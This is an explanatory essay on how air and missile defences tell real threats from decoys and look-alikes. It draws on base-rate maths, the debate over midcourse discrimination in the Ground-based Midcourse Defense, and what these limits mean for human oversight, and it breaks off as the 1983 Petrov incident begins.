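# Telling Targets from Decoys and Look-Alikes, and What the Difficulty Means for Human Oversight

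## How a sensor decides what an object is

In air and missile defence, target identification means determining whether an object picked up by a radar or camera is a real threat, a decoy, or a harmless or friendly aircraft that resembles a threat. A decoy is an object made or used so that an enemy will mistake it for a real target. "Look-alike" is a broader term for any object whose measured features match those of a target, whether by design or by chance. A missile battery that mistakes decoys for threats uses up its missiles, and one that fires at an airliner can kill the passengers. If a battery holds its fire on a real missile, it may lose what it was protecting.

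Armed forces usually keep a person somewhere in this decision, hoping the person will catch the machine's errors. How well the person can do this depends on what information they have. An officer who sees only the measurements the machine has already used is much less able to catch an error than one who can telephone an air traffic centre. The reasons are partly procedural and partly mathematical, and both are easiest to see by following one object from the first radar echo to the order to fire.

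### One track, from first echo to order

Suppose a radar beside a port detects an object 150 km away, flying at 9,000 metres and heading for the port at 800 km/h. On that course it will be overhead in about eleven minutes.

Detection means noticing that an object is there. The radar divides the sky into small cells and compares the energy returned from each with a threshold. Lowering the threshold lets the radar detect fainter objects but also makes it mistake more random noise for objects. Radars already do this well. Weiner and Rocklin, in *Discrimination Performance Requirements for Ballistic Missile Defense*, a 1994 article from the American research centre Lincoln Laboratory, note that engineers often achieve false-alarm probabilities of one in a hundred million per cell, or lower. Rates this low are necessary because a radar examines millions of cells. At one in a hundred million, a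 radar that examines ten million cells per scan reports a false object once every ten scans on average. Engineers can achieve this because they know the statistics of noise very well, and because noise, unlike a decoy, is not designed to look like a target.

The system combines repeated detections of the same object into a track, a labeled record of the object's movement. Classification then assigns the object a type based on observables, which are properties that a sensor can measure, such as speed, altitude, heat or the strength of the radar reflection. The object approaching the port has the speed and altitude of a large jet, which fits an airliner, a tanker aircraft or a bomber about equally well.

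Identification establishes whose the object is, or which particular one it is. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *JP 3-01*, the American joint doctrine on air and missile threats, distinguishes two methods. Positive identification uses evidence about the object itself: its point of origin, a visual sighting, its electronic emissions, or a coded reply from its transponder. Procedural identification uses the object's behaviour. Planners set routes, altitudes and times, and crews assume that an aircraft which keeps to them is friendly. They may assume that an aircraft is hostile if it breaks the rules and nobody has positively identified it. A logic tree called the "ID matrix" turns such evidence into a label and is applied for as long as the track lasts. The labels can be finer than friend and enemy. The U.S. Army's (2016) field manual for the Patriot air-defence missile lists friend, true friend,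 assumed friend, special friend, unknown and hostile.

Patriot batteries and warships with the Aegis combat system can also assign identities automatically. The Joint Chiefs of Staff say this saves work and time when the sky is crowded, but warn that it can lead to friendly fire, attacks on civilians, or protection for an enemy mislabelled as a friend. They give a similar warning about "formation assessment", which gives one aircraft's label to others flying near it.

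American doctrine defines "combat identification" as a characterisation of an object accurate enough to support a decision to engage it. The U.S. Air Force's *Counterair Operations* divides this into levels: whether the object is friend, foe or neutral, then what type of platform it is, then what it intends. Radar can't measure intent, so someone has to infer it from course, speed, context and whatever else is known about the situation.

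The decision to fire comes last and, under doctrine, is separate from the label. Rules of engagement, the orders governing when a crew may fire, set out what a "hostile" label permits. The Joint Chiefs also distinguish two kinds of authority. "Commit authority" allows a commander to prepare an engagement, for instance by sending a fighter to intercept, and "engagement authority" allows the shot. A unit that holds both must still make the two decisions separately.

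### Human in the loop, human on the loop

At this last step, a system with a human in the loop needs a person to approve each action. With a human on the loop, the system acts by itself while a person watches and can stop it. The jet approaching the port is eleven minutes away, so either arrangement leaves some time for thought. When a missile arrives seconds after detection, a person on the loop will find it hard to stop the system in time.

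The Pentagon uses different terms to classify weapons. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023) reproduces the official definition of an autonomous weapon as one that, after activation, "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". The definition includes weapons whose operator can override them. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (2026) roughly equates "in the loop" with the Pentagon's semi-autonomous weapons, which engage only targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has selected, and "on the loop" with its operator-supervised weapons. A weapon's category depends as much on how people operate it as on what it can do. Just Security's example is the Altius drone. Its maker, Anduril, has marketed it as having an operator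 on the loop, but Anduril's chief executive said in 2023 that the operator still makes the final decision on each target.

American policy does not require a human in the loop, as Horowitz (2025) points out in *Autonomous Weapon Systems*, though people often assume it does. There are also signs of a move towards looser human control. Targeting doctrine that the Pentagon revised in April 2026 describes present practice as "human in the loop" but envisions systems in which AI initiates actions and humans monitor them, according to a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV, *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions.

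### Three ways to look like something else

Weiner and Rocklin give several reasons why telling objects apart is harder than detecting them. The link between an object's physical properties and a sensor's measurements may be poorly understood, and the objects come in many types. Where there are decoys, an attacker is also trying to make the measurements of decoys and targets match, either by making decoys look like targets or by making targets look like decoys. Measurements can also match without anyone intending it.

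The familiar kind of decoy imitates the target, which Weiner and Rocklin call simulation. Robitaille (2025), writing for Finabel, an organisation of European land forces, describes the inflatable Sherman tanks and dummy landing craft that the Allies set out in south-east England in 1944 to suggest a landing at Calais instead of Normandy. A balloon released beside a warhead in space has the same purpose. Such decoys cause false alarms, in which the defender mistakes a harmless object for a threat and fires a missile at it or moves troops in response. Drawing on earlier writing, Robitaille notes that a decoy is worthwhile only if it costs less than what it imitates and less than the enemy spends on finding or destroying it.

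In antisimulation, the attacker instead makes the real target look like its decoys. A defender who has learned to ignore decoys then ignores the target too. Calling a threat harmless in this way is a miss, which Weiner and Rocklin call "leakage". They regard it as the more serious error in missile defence because the warhead gets through. An attacker can also vary or obscure the features of both decoys and warheads, so that there is no typical warhead or typical decoy to recognise.

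Other objects resemble a target by accident. An airliner that departs late may have the same speed, height and heading as a bomber, and a friendly jet returning from a raid comes from the same direction as an enemy one. In a missile attack, spent hardware and debris travel with the warheads. Of these look-alikes, the airliner carries the most people, and its crew may not know that anyone doubts its identity.

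### What a missing reply means

Identification friend or foe (IFF) is the main technical means of recognising a friendly jet. An interrogator on the ground, a ship or an aircraft sends a coded radio query, and a transponder on the other aircraft sends back a coded reply. Air traffic control uses a related civil system, which sends the query at 1,030 MHz and receives the aircraft's identity and altitude at 1,090 MHz, according to European Security & Defence's *Identification Friend or Foe* (2022). The military modes add cryptography. A transponder needs the right key to recognise a valid query and produce a valid reply, so an enemy without the key cannot easily pass as a friend.

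DOT&E's *Mark XIIA IFF*, an entry in the Pentagon test office's report for 2013, describes the newer military version, Mode 5. Mode 5 encrypts both query and reply, and delays replies by random amounts so that those from aircraft flying close together do not overlap. It also has a "lethal interrogation", a last query before a weapon is fired, which draws a reply even from a transponder on standby. This feature is useful because pilots sometimes silence their transponders when an enemy might be listening, as a manufacturer's spokesman explained in Breaking Defense's *Just Like Top Gun* (2020).

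A valid reply is strong evidence that an aircraft is friendly, but a missing reply doesn't establish what the aircraft is. The transponder may have failed or hold yesterday's key, or a hill may block the line of sight the system needs. The aircraft may also be an airliner, which carries no military transponder, or it may be hostile. According to DOT&E, Mode 5 identifies friendly platforms that carry the equipment, and sorting enemies from neutrals takes other techniques as well. The same spokesman in Breaking Defense said that a pilot needs both a "lack of friendly" and a "positive hostile" before engaging. The Air, Land, Sea Application Center's *MTTP for Combat Identification in a Joint Integrated Air Defense System (IFF)* (2002) tells forces to plan for abnormal operation of Mode 4, the predecessor of Mode 5. Patriot crews encountered such problems in the 2003 Iraq war.

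### Base rates

What a crew should conclude from a piece of evidence depends on the base rate, the share of tracked objects that are hostile. Suppose a system tracks 1,000 objects, 10 of them hostile. It correctly flags 95% of the hostile objects and mistakenly flags 5% of the other 990. On average, it flags 9.5 hostile objects and 49.5 harmless ones, so only about 16% of the 59 flagged objects are hostile.

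People tend to expect a figure near 95%, because they hear "95% accurate" and apply it to the flagged track in front of them. The 95% answers a different question, namely how often the system flags a track given that the track is hostile. Bayes' rule connects the two, and it is simplest in terms of odds:

odds of a threat after the measurement = odds before × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability of the measurement if the object is a threat, divided by its probability if the object is not. Here the odds before the flag are 10 to 990, or 1 to 99, and the flag has a likelihood ratio of 0.95 / 0.05 = 19. Multiplying the two gives odds of 19 to 99, or a 16% probability that the object is a threat. On a day when half of all tracks are hostile, the same system starts at odds of 1 to 1 and ends at 19 to 1, so 95% of its flags are right.

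A second flag, from a different sensor of equal quality whose errors are independent of the first sensor's, would multiply the odds by 19 again, to 361 to 99, a probability of 78%. A second look at the same radar return, by another program or by a tired officer with the same display, tends to repeat the original error, so it multiplies the odds by much less than 19.

The same reasoning applies to a missing IFF reply, whose value as evidence depends almost entirely on whether somebody has accounted for the civil traffic. Suppose the 990 tracks that are not hostile are 190 friendly military aircraft and 800 airliners, that hostile aircraft never give a valid military reply, and that friendly military aircraft fail to give one 2% of the time. Silence is then 50 times as probable from a hostile aircraft as from a friendly military one. But airliners never reply to the military query either, so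 silence does not help distinguish them from hostile aircraft (the likelihood ratio is exactly 1). Of roughly 814 silent tracks, 10 are hostile, a little over 1%. If other evidence has already ruled out the airliners, about 14 silent tracks remain, and 10 of them are hostile.

### The limit that no processing can pass

A perfect imitation produces every possible measurement with the same probability as the real object. The likelihood ratio is therefore 1 whatever the sensor records, and the measurement does not change the odds set by the base rate. If there is one warhead among ten perfect decoys, each object has a 1 in 11 chance of being the warhead both before and after the measurement, and more computing power does not change this.

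Most imitations are imperfect, and for those there is an exact limit. Any rule for labelling objects amounts to choosing a set A of measurements that count as "threat". Write T(A) for the probability that a real threat produces a measurement in A, and H(A) for the probability that a harmless object does. The miss rate is 1 − T(A) and the false-alarm rate is H(A), so

miss rate + false-alarm rate = 1 − [T(A) − H(A)]

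The maximum of T(A) − H(A) over all choices of A is the total variation distance between the two distributions of measurements. This distance is 0 when the distributions are identical and 1 when they do not overlap. The lowest possible sum of the two error rates is therefore 1 minus this distance. The rule that achieves this minimum includes in A every measurement with a likelihood ratio above 1.

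Weiner and Rocklin use a convenient model in which measurements of warheads and decoys form two bell curves of the same width. Their "k factor" is the distance between the two peaks divided by the standard deviation. When k is 0, no threshold does better than random guessing. The table applies the limit to this model. Its last column uses the earlier example of one warhead among ten decoys, with the threshold halfway between the peaks, and gives the base rate at k = 0.

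| k factor | Total variation distance | Lowest sum of miss and false-alarm rates | Share of "warhead" labels that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 9% |
| 1 | 0.38 | 0.62 | 18% |
| 2 | 0.68 | 0.32 | 35% |
| 3 | 0.87 | 0.13 | 58% |
| 4 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 81% |

The system in the earlier example, with 5% misses and 5% false alarms, would need a k of about 3.3. Moving the threshold reduces one error rate but raises the other, and at a given k their sum cannot fall below the figure in the table. This limit applies to any method of processing the same measurements, so an experienced officer who sees only those measurements on a screen is as subject to it as a neural network.

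Some of the overlap between warheads and decoys comes from measurement error, which a better sensor reduces. The rest comes from real variation among the objects, and Weiner and Rocklin stress that this part would remain even with a perfect sensor. If a decoy fully matches the target in the property the sensor measures, telling them apart requires measuring a different property or using outside information.

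A new observable is another property in which the objects differ. In the bell-curve model, two independent measurements with k factors of 1 and 3 have a combined k factor of √(1² + 3²), or about 3.2, so adding a weak sensor to a strong one helps only a little. Outside information can help far more. Robitaille reports that the Serbian army's decoys in the 1999 Kosovo war included inflatable bridges, and that the army placed some of its decoys where there were no roads or other infrastructure. Anyone with a map can tell that a bridge in such a place is a decoy, however real it looks. Similarly, a flight plan or a call to the departure airport could identify the jet approaching the port when no further radar measurement would.

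### When to fire

A probability is not yet a decision. Let p be the probability that the object is a threat, C(false alarm) the cost of firing at a harmless object, and C(miss) the cost of holding fire on a real threat. Count correct decisions as costing nothing. Firing then has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C(false alarm), and holding fire an expected cost of p × C(miss). Firing is the cheaper choice when

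p > C(false alarm) / [C(false alarm) + C(miss)]

If the two errors are equally bad, the threshold is 50%. If a miss is nine times as bad, because the object may carry a nuclear warhead and a false alarm would waste only one interceptor, the threshold drops to 10%. If a false alarm is four times as bad, it rises to 80%. Firing at a flagged track from the example, at 16%, is justified only if a miss would be more than about five times as bad as a false alarm. Few commanders would judge it that much worse when the alternative is probably an airliner.

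The Joint Chiefs of Staff describe the same trade-off in words. When many attackers come at once, perhaps with weapons of mass destruction, they say it may be necessary to accept weaker identification and a higher risk of friendly fire so that no "leaker" reaches its target. They add that this "remains a commander's decision". That seems right logically as well as by rank, because the costs in the formula are judgments about lives and military loss that a sensor cannot make.

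The formula treats each object alone, but a battery has a fixed stock of missiles, so a shot now may mean no shot later. Weiner and Rocklin show that the best rule under a fixed stock is still a threshold on the likelihood ratio, set so that the expected number of shots equals the number of interceptors. In their calculations, the defence does better if it has time to look at the whole attack first and fire at the most threat-like objects than if it judges objects one by one as they arrive. The formula also allows only two options, while a crew can sometimes wait, look again or pass the case to someone else.

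### Opponents who change the numbers

The calculations so far apply only if future objects resemble past ones, and an intelligent opponent has reason to change them. Suppose a defence measured its 95% detection rate and 5% false-alarm rate against last year's decoys, and relies on one property to tell them from warheads. Once the opponent learns which property that is, it will build decoys that match warheads more closely on it. If the false-alarm rate then rises to 50%, the likelihood ratio of a flag falls from 19 to 1.9, and a flag gives little evidence that an object is a warhead, even though the defence measured the original rates correctly. Antisimulation, which disguises warheads as decoys, lowers the detection rate instead.

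The attacker also chooses the base rate. Weiner and Rocklin treat the problem as a game with a fixed order of moves. The defence builds its sensors and interceptors. The attacker, who knows how many interceptors there are and may know the k factor, picks the mix of warheads and decoys that gets the most warheads through. The defence then sets its threshold. In one of their examples, a missile can carry ten decoys in place of each warhead, and the defence has two layers. When the first layer has as many interceptors as the attacker's full load of warheads, the attacker does best by exchanging 18% of the warheads for decoys. A full load of 100 warheads would become 82 warheads and 180 decoys, a base rate of 31%. When the defence has more than about 1.6 times as many interceptors as that full load, the best attack uses no decoys, and the base rate rises to 100%. A defender who had estimated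 the base rate from earlier attacks would be badly wrong because the defence had since improved.

They propose judging a defence by how it performs against the attack it handles worst, rather than by its average over past attacks. This works for a designer who can list the attacks an opponent could carry out, but less well for a crew facing something that isn't on the list. Error rates are more dependable for accidental look-alikes such as airliners, which aren't trying to deceive the radar. Rates measured on ordinary civil traffic should hold as long as the traffic stays ordinary, though it may not in a war.

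## Warheads and decoys in space

An attacker has the most control over what a defender measures while the warhead is outside the atmosphere, where a balloon can fly beside it for 20 minutes or more. The United States built its Ground-based Midcourse Defense (GMD) to stop a small number of nuclear warheads during that part of their flight. GMD has 44 interceptors in Alaska and California. Each carries a "kill vehicle", a craft about 1.4 metres long that steers into a warhead's path and destroys it by colliding with it. Physicists and defence analysts have argued for more than 25 years about whether the kill vehicle would pick the right object.

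### Why a balloon keeps pace with a warhead

The American Physical Society's *Strategic Ballistic Missile Defense* (2025) divides the flight of an intercontinental missile into phases. In the boost phase, the engines burn for three to five minutes. In the midcourse phase, the warhead coasts through space for about 20 to 30 minutes on a flight from North Korea to the continental United States. The terminal phase begins when the warhead re-enters the air at an altitude of about 100 km and lasts less than a minute.

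During midcourse, gravity is almost the only force on the warhead. Gravity pulls harder on a heavy object than on a light one, but the heavy object also takes proportionally more force to accelerate, so mass cancels out. At a distance r from the Earth's centre, every object accelerates towards it at

a = GM / r²

where G is the gravitational constant and M is the mass of the Earth. A balloon released gently beside a warhead therefore follows nearly the same path. If it leaves with a sideways push of one metre per second, it will be something like a kilometre away after 25 minutes, still part of what engineers call the threat cloud. The missile's last stage and other discarded hardware travel in the cloud too, so a defence has to pick out the warhead even when the attacker has sent no decoys.

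Air drag, unlike gravity, does separate light objects from heavy ones. It slows an object at the rate

deceleration = ρv²CA / 2m

where ρ is the density of the air, v the speed, C a number that depends on shape, A the frontal area and m the mass. If two objects have the same size, shape and speed but one is a hundred times lighter, the lighter one slows a hundred times as fast. The balloon drops behind and the warhead emerges from the cloud, but only in the last minute, once the air is thick enough. Heavier decoys keep up for longer, at the price of weight that the missile could have given to warheads.

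A defence that waited for air drag to separate decoys from warheads would need interceptors near every place it protected. The Army's THAAD system, which works partly inside the atmosphere, has a range of up to 200 km, and the American Physical Society notes that defending the whole country would require many such sites. Although GMD can cover the country from two sites, its kill vehicles have to select a target before drag begins to separate the objects.

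### What the sensors can measure

The most obvious difference between a warhead and a balloon is mass, and no sensor can measure mass from a distance. As Weiner and Rocklin explain, the defence has to estimate it from measurements such as how an object moves, and objects with different masses can produce the same measurements.

Radar measures an object's distance, its speed and the strength of its reflection. *How It Works*, an explainer from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, says that low-frequency radars can follow the cloud but have trouble telling the objects in it apart. Higher-frequency X-band radars produce much sharper images. GMD's large X-band radar sits on a floating platform that must be in position beforehand, and its field of view is too narrow to watch several missiles at once. A newer radar in Alaska can watch several missiles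 for a long time, but at a lower resolution.

The kill vehicle's own infrared sensors measure each object's brightness in several wavelength bands and how that brightness fluctuates. They cannot make out an object's shape until it is too late to switch to another object. *Decoys Used in Missile Defense Intercept Tests, 1999-2018* (Wright, 2019), a review for the Union of Concerned Scientists, an American advocacy group, describes a detector of 256 by 256 elements. With the one-degree field of view Wright assumes, each element covers about 34 metres at a distance of 500 km and about one metre at 16 km, which is roughly two seconds from impact. Until then, a warhead appears only as a point of light. Even an advanced kill vehicle could shift its course by only about 20 metres in the final second, and the objects may be hundreds of metres or several kilometres apart.

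### Ten objects and four interceptors

Suppose a missile releases a warhead and nine decoys that the sensors cannot tell from it. The defence has four interceptors, each of which destroys the object it is aimed at half the time, independently of the others. If it aims them at four different objects, the chance of destroying the warhead is

4/10 × 0.5 = 20%

If the sensors could pick out the warhead, all four interceptors could go after it, and the chance would be

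1 − 0.5⁴ = 94%

Better interceptors do not close this gap, because even four perfect ones, fired at four of the ten objects, would destroy the warhead only 40% of the time. The table shows that ruling out some of the decoys helps a good deal.

| Objects that could still be the warhead | Best use of four interceptors | Chance of destroying the warhead |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | One at each of four objects | 20% |
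| 5 | One at each of four objects | 40% |
| 4 | One at each object | 50% |
| 2 | Two at each object | 75% |
| 1 | All four at the warhead | 94% |

The defence could also restore the 94% by firing four interceptors at each of the ten objects, but stopping one missile would then take 40 of GMD's 44 interceptors. This is close to the actual plan, which the American Physical Society describes as firing four or five interceptors at each object the system cannot rule out.

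The defence could instead fire one interceptor, check the result and fire again only if necessary. This saves interceptors once the defence knows which object to shoot at, but it does not improve the odds in the example. Four interceptors still destroy two objects on average, and each object has a one in ten chance of being the warhead, so the chance of destroying the warhead remains 20%. Nobody has tested GMD in this mode, and its space-based damage sensors were not designed to tell a destroyed warhead from a destroyed decoy.

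The 94% also depends on the interceptors failing independently. If all four share a design flaw that makes them fail together half the time, firing four is no better than firing one, and the chance of a hit is 50% even with the warhead in plain view.

### The argument of the 2000 study

The best-known argument that an attacker could produce such a cloud is *Countermeasures* (Sessler, Cornwall and colleagues, 2000), by eleven physicists and engineers. *Countermeasures* assumes that the planned American defence would have every sensor and interceptor intended for 2010 or later, but still concludes that any country able to deploy a long-range missile could also deploy countermeasures that would defeat the system.

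Antisimulation means disguising the warhead as a decoy. To imitate a warhead well, a decoy has to match it on every property the defence measures. It is easier to put the warhead inside a balloon and release many empty balloons with it. The defence may know exactly what a bare warhead looks like, but it sees only balloons. If the disguise is good, the likelihood ratio is close to 1 for every object.

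Sessler and colleagues also think the attacker has the advantage in general. The defender has to commit to a design first, which the attacker can then study. The defence needs more demanding technology and must work the first time, and the standard of success is high because one nuclear warhead can destroy a city.

The 2000 study is an engineering analysis based on open sources, without flight tests of the proposed decoys. Its authors did not believe that classified information would change their conclusions. The study has some support from American intelligence agencies, which judged in 1999 that new missile powers would probably have countermeasures, including simple balloon decoys, by the time they flight-tested intercontinental missiles. The American Physical Society's 2025 report agrees that balloons can mimic a warhead, but it should not count as an independent finding because it cites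 the 2000 study for this and shares an author with it, Steve Fetter.

### What scientists with classified access concluded

Congress ordered JASON, a panel of scientists that advises the American government, to examine discrimination, the task of telling warheads from everything else. The Missile Defense Agency, which develops GMD, opened its files to the panel, access that was not available for the 2000 study. *MDA Discrimination* (2010) is the unclassified summary of JASON's work. The government released it in October 2016 under the Freedom of Information Act, according to the Federation of American Scientists.

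JASON agreed with the critics that an attacker with reasonable time, money and expertise can "in principle" field countermeasures "that the defense cannot handle at any reasonable marginal cost". But it also found that much remained to be learned about how feasible and effective such countermeasures are in practice. It suggested that the defence try to make them difficult, costly and uncertain for the attacker, which is a more modest goal than defeating them.

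The panel said the agency had a good record of hitting test warheads, though often in conditions that did not challenge its ability to tell warheads from other objects. It also said an outside review persuaded the agency in 2006 to take a more realistic view of countermeasures. Expensive equipment and existing contracts, both based on the old assumptions, then slowed the change. The evidence for several of these findings remains in the classified report, so outsiders have to take them partly on trust.

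### Which decoys flew in the tests

In 1997 and 1998, before its first intercept attempt, the agency's predecessor flew two kill vehicles past a group of objects to record how they looked. The sensors could not distinguish some of the objects from the mock warhead. Wright, who reviewed the 18 intercept tests from 1999 to 2018, reports that none of them included the decoys that had proved hard to distinguish.

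| Tests | Decoys | Result for discrimination |
|---|---|---|
| 1999 (one) | One large balloon | Balloon about six times as bright as the mock warhead |
| 2000 (two) | The same | Kill vehicle's sensor failed in one test; kill vehicle did not separate from its rocket in the other |
| 2001 (two) | One slightly smaller balloon | Balloon probably more than three times as bright |
| March and October 2002 (two) | One large and two small balloons | Large balloon much brighter, small ones much dimmer |
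| December 2002 to 2005 (three) | Not described | Interceptor problems ended each test early |
| 2006 and 2007 (two) | None | No decoys to reject |
| 2008 (one) | Planned | Balloons did not deploy |
| 2010 to 2013 (three) | Planned | Kill vehicle failed or did not separate |
| 2014 (one) | Apparently two | Agency rated the task near its minimum level |
| 2017 (one) | Apparently one | Decoy much dimmer |

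Going by this record, at most seven of the 18 tests combined decoys that deployed with a kill vehicle that worked to the end.

The kill vehicle also had help from engineers, who loaded it beforehand with the predicted appearance of each object so that it could look for the one that matched the warhead. In one of the tests in 2000, the balloon did not inflate properly, and a television crew filmed Ronald Kadish, who ran the programme, saying, "The decoy is not going to look exactly like what we expected." He called this an unexpected problem for the system. Because the kill vehicle never separated from its rocket, nobody learned whether it would still have picked out the warhead.

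Wright points to other favourable conditions. In a 2001 test, the target missile seems to have released its objects nearly in line with the approaching kill vehicle, so they all stayed in the kill vehicle's narrow field of view. In a 2017 test, the mock warhead spun steadily and gave a constant signal, whereas a North Korean warhead might tumble and give a flickering one.

Starting with easy decoys made sense because the tests were mainly meant to find out whether one object could hit another at a closing speed of more than 7 km per second. But testers who choose the decoys also choose the k factor, the measure of separation from the previous section. The successful tests show that the kill vehicle can distinguish objects that differ greatly and in ways specified in advance, but they do not provide an estimate of k for decoys that an opponent would choose.

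There is less evidence about the later tests. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Shielded from Oversight* (2016) reports that the agency announced in May 2002 that it would classify details of its test targets. Wright therefore had to infer the decoys used in the 2014 and 2017 tests largely from released videos.

The Missile Defense Agency (MDA) rejects the criticism and describes its targets and countermeasures as "threat-representative". It called its 2017 test "exactly the scenario" to expect in an attack, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *May 2017 Missile Defense Test Was Not Held Under Real-World Conditions* (2018). Its director, Samuel Greaves, told Reuters in 2017 that the "MDA tests against the types of threats we expect our adversaries could employ". In the same Reuters report, excerpted in the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Senior Science Fellow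 Philip Coyle Quoted in Reuters* (2017), Coyle, a former head of Pentagon testing, said the decoys looked like "specks of sand" beside a bright warhead.

Greaves and Coyle could both be right. A dim decoy is a fair test if North Korea would use dim decoys. Their disagreement is then about what North Korea would do, which the agency has mostly judged for itself. It developed its threat models in-house, and the American Physical Society, citing congressional auditors, reports that the Defense Intelligence Agency had not validated them.

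The fairest current assessment of GMD is probably *Missile Defense System (MDS)*, the fiscal year 2025 report from DOT&E, the Pentagon's test office. DOT&E concludes that GMD has shown it can stop a small number of missiles with "simple countermeasures" if all the supporting sensors are working. It also finds that the Missile Defense Agency often designs flight tests to demonstrate a specific new capability rather than to be realistic, and that opponents' missiles are developing faster than the test targets that represent them.

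### The case that good decoys are hard to build

CSIS's *Countermeasures, Penetration Aids, and Missile Defense* argues that the critics have made decoys sound too easy and that the literature relies far too heavily on the 2000 study. It examines what happened when governments tried to build decoys. By 1978 the United States had spent $1.9 billion ($9.4 billion in 2024 dollars) on a programme to get warheads past Soviet defences with decoys and other means. The Navy's first set of countermeasures for its Polaris missile took nearly three years to deliver and could not have beaten the Soviet defence, because the designers had misjudged the Soviet radars. According to the man who designed the Soviet defence, radar operators in a 1961 test told inflatable decoys from the missile and intercepted it.

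A decoy that works in the laboratory may not work in space against a sensor its builder has never seen. To find out, an attacker needs flight tests and radars like the defender's, and both are expensive. The United States might also observe the tests and learn to recognise the decoys, according to a 2012 National Academies study, cited by CSIS, that is otherwise harshly critical of GMD. Even a decoy that passes its tests can become useless if the defender updates its software without the attacker knowing. The U.S. Air Force concluded in 1969 that the least risky attack against a sophisticated defence used warheads without decoys.

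The second part of the case is that the defence can combine different sensors. CSIS's explainer calls discrimination "hard but not insurmountable" if those sensors are spread across land, sea, air and space. A decoy would then have to match the warhead on several properties at once, and from several directions. Infrared satellites can view the cloud from the side, against the cold background of space, and might follow each object from the moment of its release. Development is slow. According to DOT&E, the new radar in Alaska tracked a realistic long-range target in June 2025 and passed its data to GMD for a simulated intercept. A satellite sensor meant for discrimination is still in development. Antisimulation, however, is meant to remove the differences that combined sensors would detect.

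The combat evidence is harder to interpret. CSIS points out that American-built defences in Ukraine have intercepted Russian missiles equipped with countermeasures, which shows that countermeasures can fail. But Patriot, the American system there, engages shorter-range missiles at altitudes where the air has already stripped away light decoys. DOT&E also has no access to the Army's data on Patriot's performance in Ukraine. In the 1991 Gulf War, however, Iraqi Scud missiles tended to break up on re-entry, and JASON counts their debris and wobbling flight as an accidental but effective countermeasure against Patriot. Neither war tested a defence against a long-range missile in midcourse.

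The history that CSIS describes is good evidence that a new missile power's first decoys could fail, but a weaker reason to rely on their failing. The United States spent much of the money on making nearly certain that its retaliation would get through. A government that only wants Washington to doubt its defence can accept less certainty. The American Physical Society adds that an attacker might need flight tests for decoys that imitate a warhead, but could perhaps test a disguised warhead adequately on the ground, unobserved. If so, the cost argument is weakest for disguised warheads, the method that the 2000 study emphasised.

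### Interceptors in orbit

In January 2025 President Trump ordered a multilayered defence, now called Golden Dome, that includes weapons in space. Congress has identified close to $24 billion to begin the work in fiscal year 2026, according to the Heritage Foundation's *2026 Index of US Military Strength* (2026). Orbiting interceptors are attractive partly because they might hit a missile while its engines are still burning, before it can release any decoys.

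In *Space-based interceptors make even less sense now* (Defense One, February 2026), two MIT physicists explained why it is difficult to hit a missile while its engines burn. The burn lasts only about three minutes and satellites do not stay over one place, so the United States would need several thousand interceptors in orbit to keep two within reach of a single missile, and tens of thousands for a salvo of ten. The Pentagon and its contractors have therefore begun to propose orbiting interceptors for the midcourse phase as well, which would give each one perhaps 15 minutes to reach its target and reduce the number required. But the missiles would have released their decoys by then, so the defence would again have to tell decoys from warheads, and at a higher price, because it would have to replace the satellites about every ten years.

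The physicists seem right about this particular change. Moving an interceptor into orbit doesn't by itself give the defence a new property to measure, so four orbiting interceptors facing the ten objects in the example would still have a 20% chance. Satellites with better sensors might improve the odds, so the CSIS argument supports observing from space more strongly than shooting from there. The Heritage Foundation, which supports a larger defence, warns that North Korean or Iranian missiles and countermeasures may become far more sophisticated as technology gets cheaper. That is a reason to want more protection, but it also casts doubt on any layer that has to recognise a warhead among decoys.

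### Judgments made before the launch

Twenty minutes is long by the standards of air defence, and officers may have several of those minutes to decide whether to fire and how many interceptors to use. The kill vehicle's onboard computer selects the target later, after the cloud comes into view about a minute before impact, with only limited help from the ground. A person asked to approve that selection would be looking at the same few points of light.

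The most important human judgments therefore come before the attack, when analysts decide which warheads and decoys to describe in the data that the kill vehicle carries. If they guess wrong, every interceptor carries the same mistake, and firing more of them does not correct it. JASON wanted the agency's staff to work alongside intelligence analysts partly for this reason.

Test design is another such judgment. A flight test costs $200 million to $300 million and is the most visible sign of whether the system works, so programme managers have little incentive to fly a decoy that might fool it. JASON proposed an independent agency that would design countermeasures, simulate them and, where it seemed warranted, fly them in intercept tests. Money can also limit what the tests reveal. In December 2024, DOT&E rejected the Missile Defense Agency's overall test plan because the plan lacked the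 resources for future flight tests.

People running a missile-defence simulation may also see its result without seeing the assumed chance of each interceptor hitting. When the agency demonstrated a simulation to journalists in 2004, the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Missile Defense Agency Confusing Video Games with Reality* (2004) said that it assumed far too high a chance. If each interceptor has a 90% chance of hitting, four aimed at a known warhead are almost certain to destroy it. If each has a 20% chance, the four together have a 59% chance of destroying it.

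Finally, firing doctrine has to set how much of the interceptor stock to use against one missile. Firing four interceptors at each object in a cloud of ten would use 40 and leave four. Whether that is acceptable depends on how likely a second missile is and which cities it might reach. Planners can debate both questions for months beforehand, but an officer would have only minutes during an attack.

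## People interpreting ambiguous warnings in 1983, 1988 and 2020

Missile-defence planners can take months over their main judgments, but in three incidents a person had only minutes to judge an uncertain warning. In 1983 a Soviet officer correctly decided that a report of incoming American missiles was false. In 1988 the captain of an American cruiser mistook an Iranian airliner for an attacking fighter and shot it down, killing all 290 people on board. An Iranian missile operator made a similar mistake in 2020, killing 176 people.

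The outcomes of the three incidents depended a good deal on whether the person had information from a source other than the doubtful sensor, how long he had, and what he risked by waiting. People often cite the 1983 incident as evidence that humans catch machine errors, but the 1988 and 2020 incidents make that hard to accept as a general rule.

### The Soviet alarm of September 1983

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was commanding an early-warning bunker south of Moscow when an alarm indicated a missile launch from Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana. Reports of four more launches followed. Petrov's centre had to judge whether such warnings were real before passing them to the main early-warning command.

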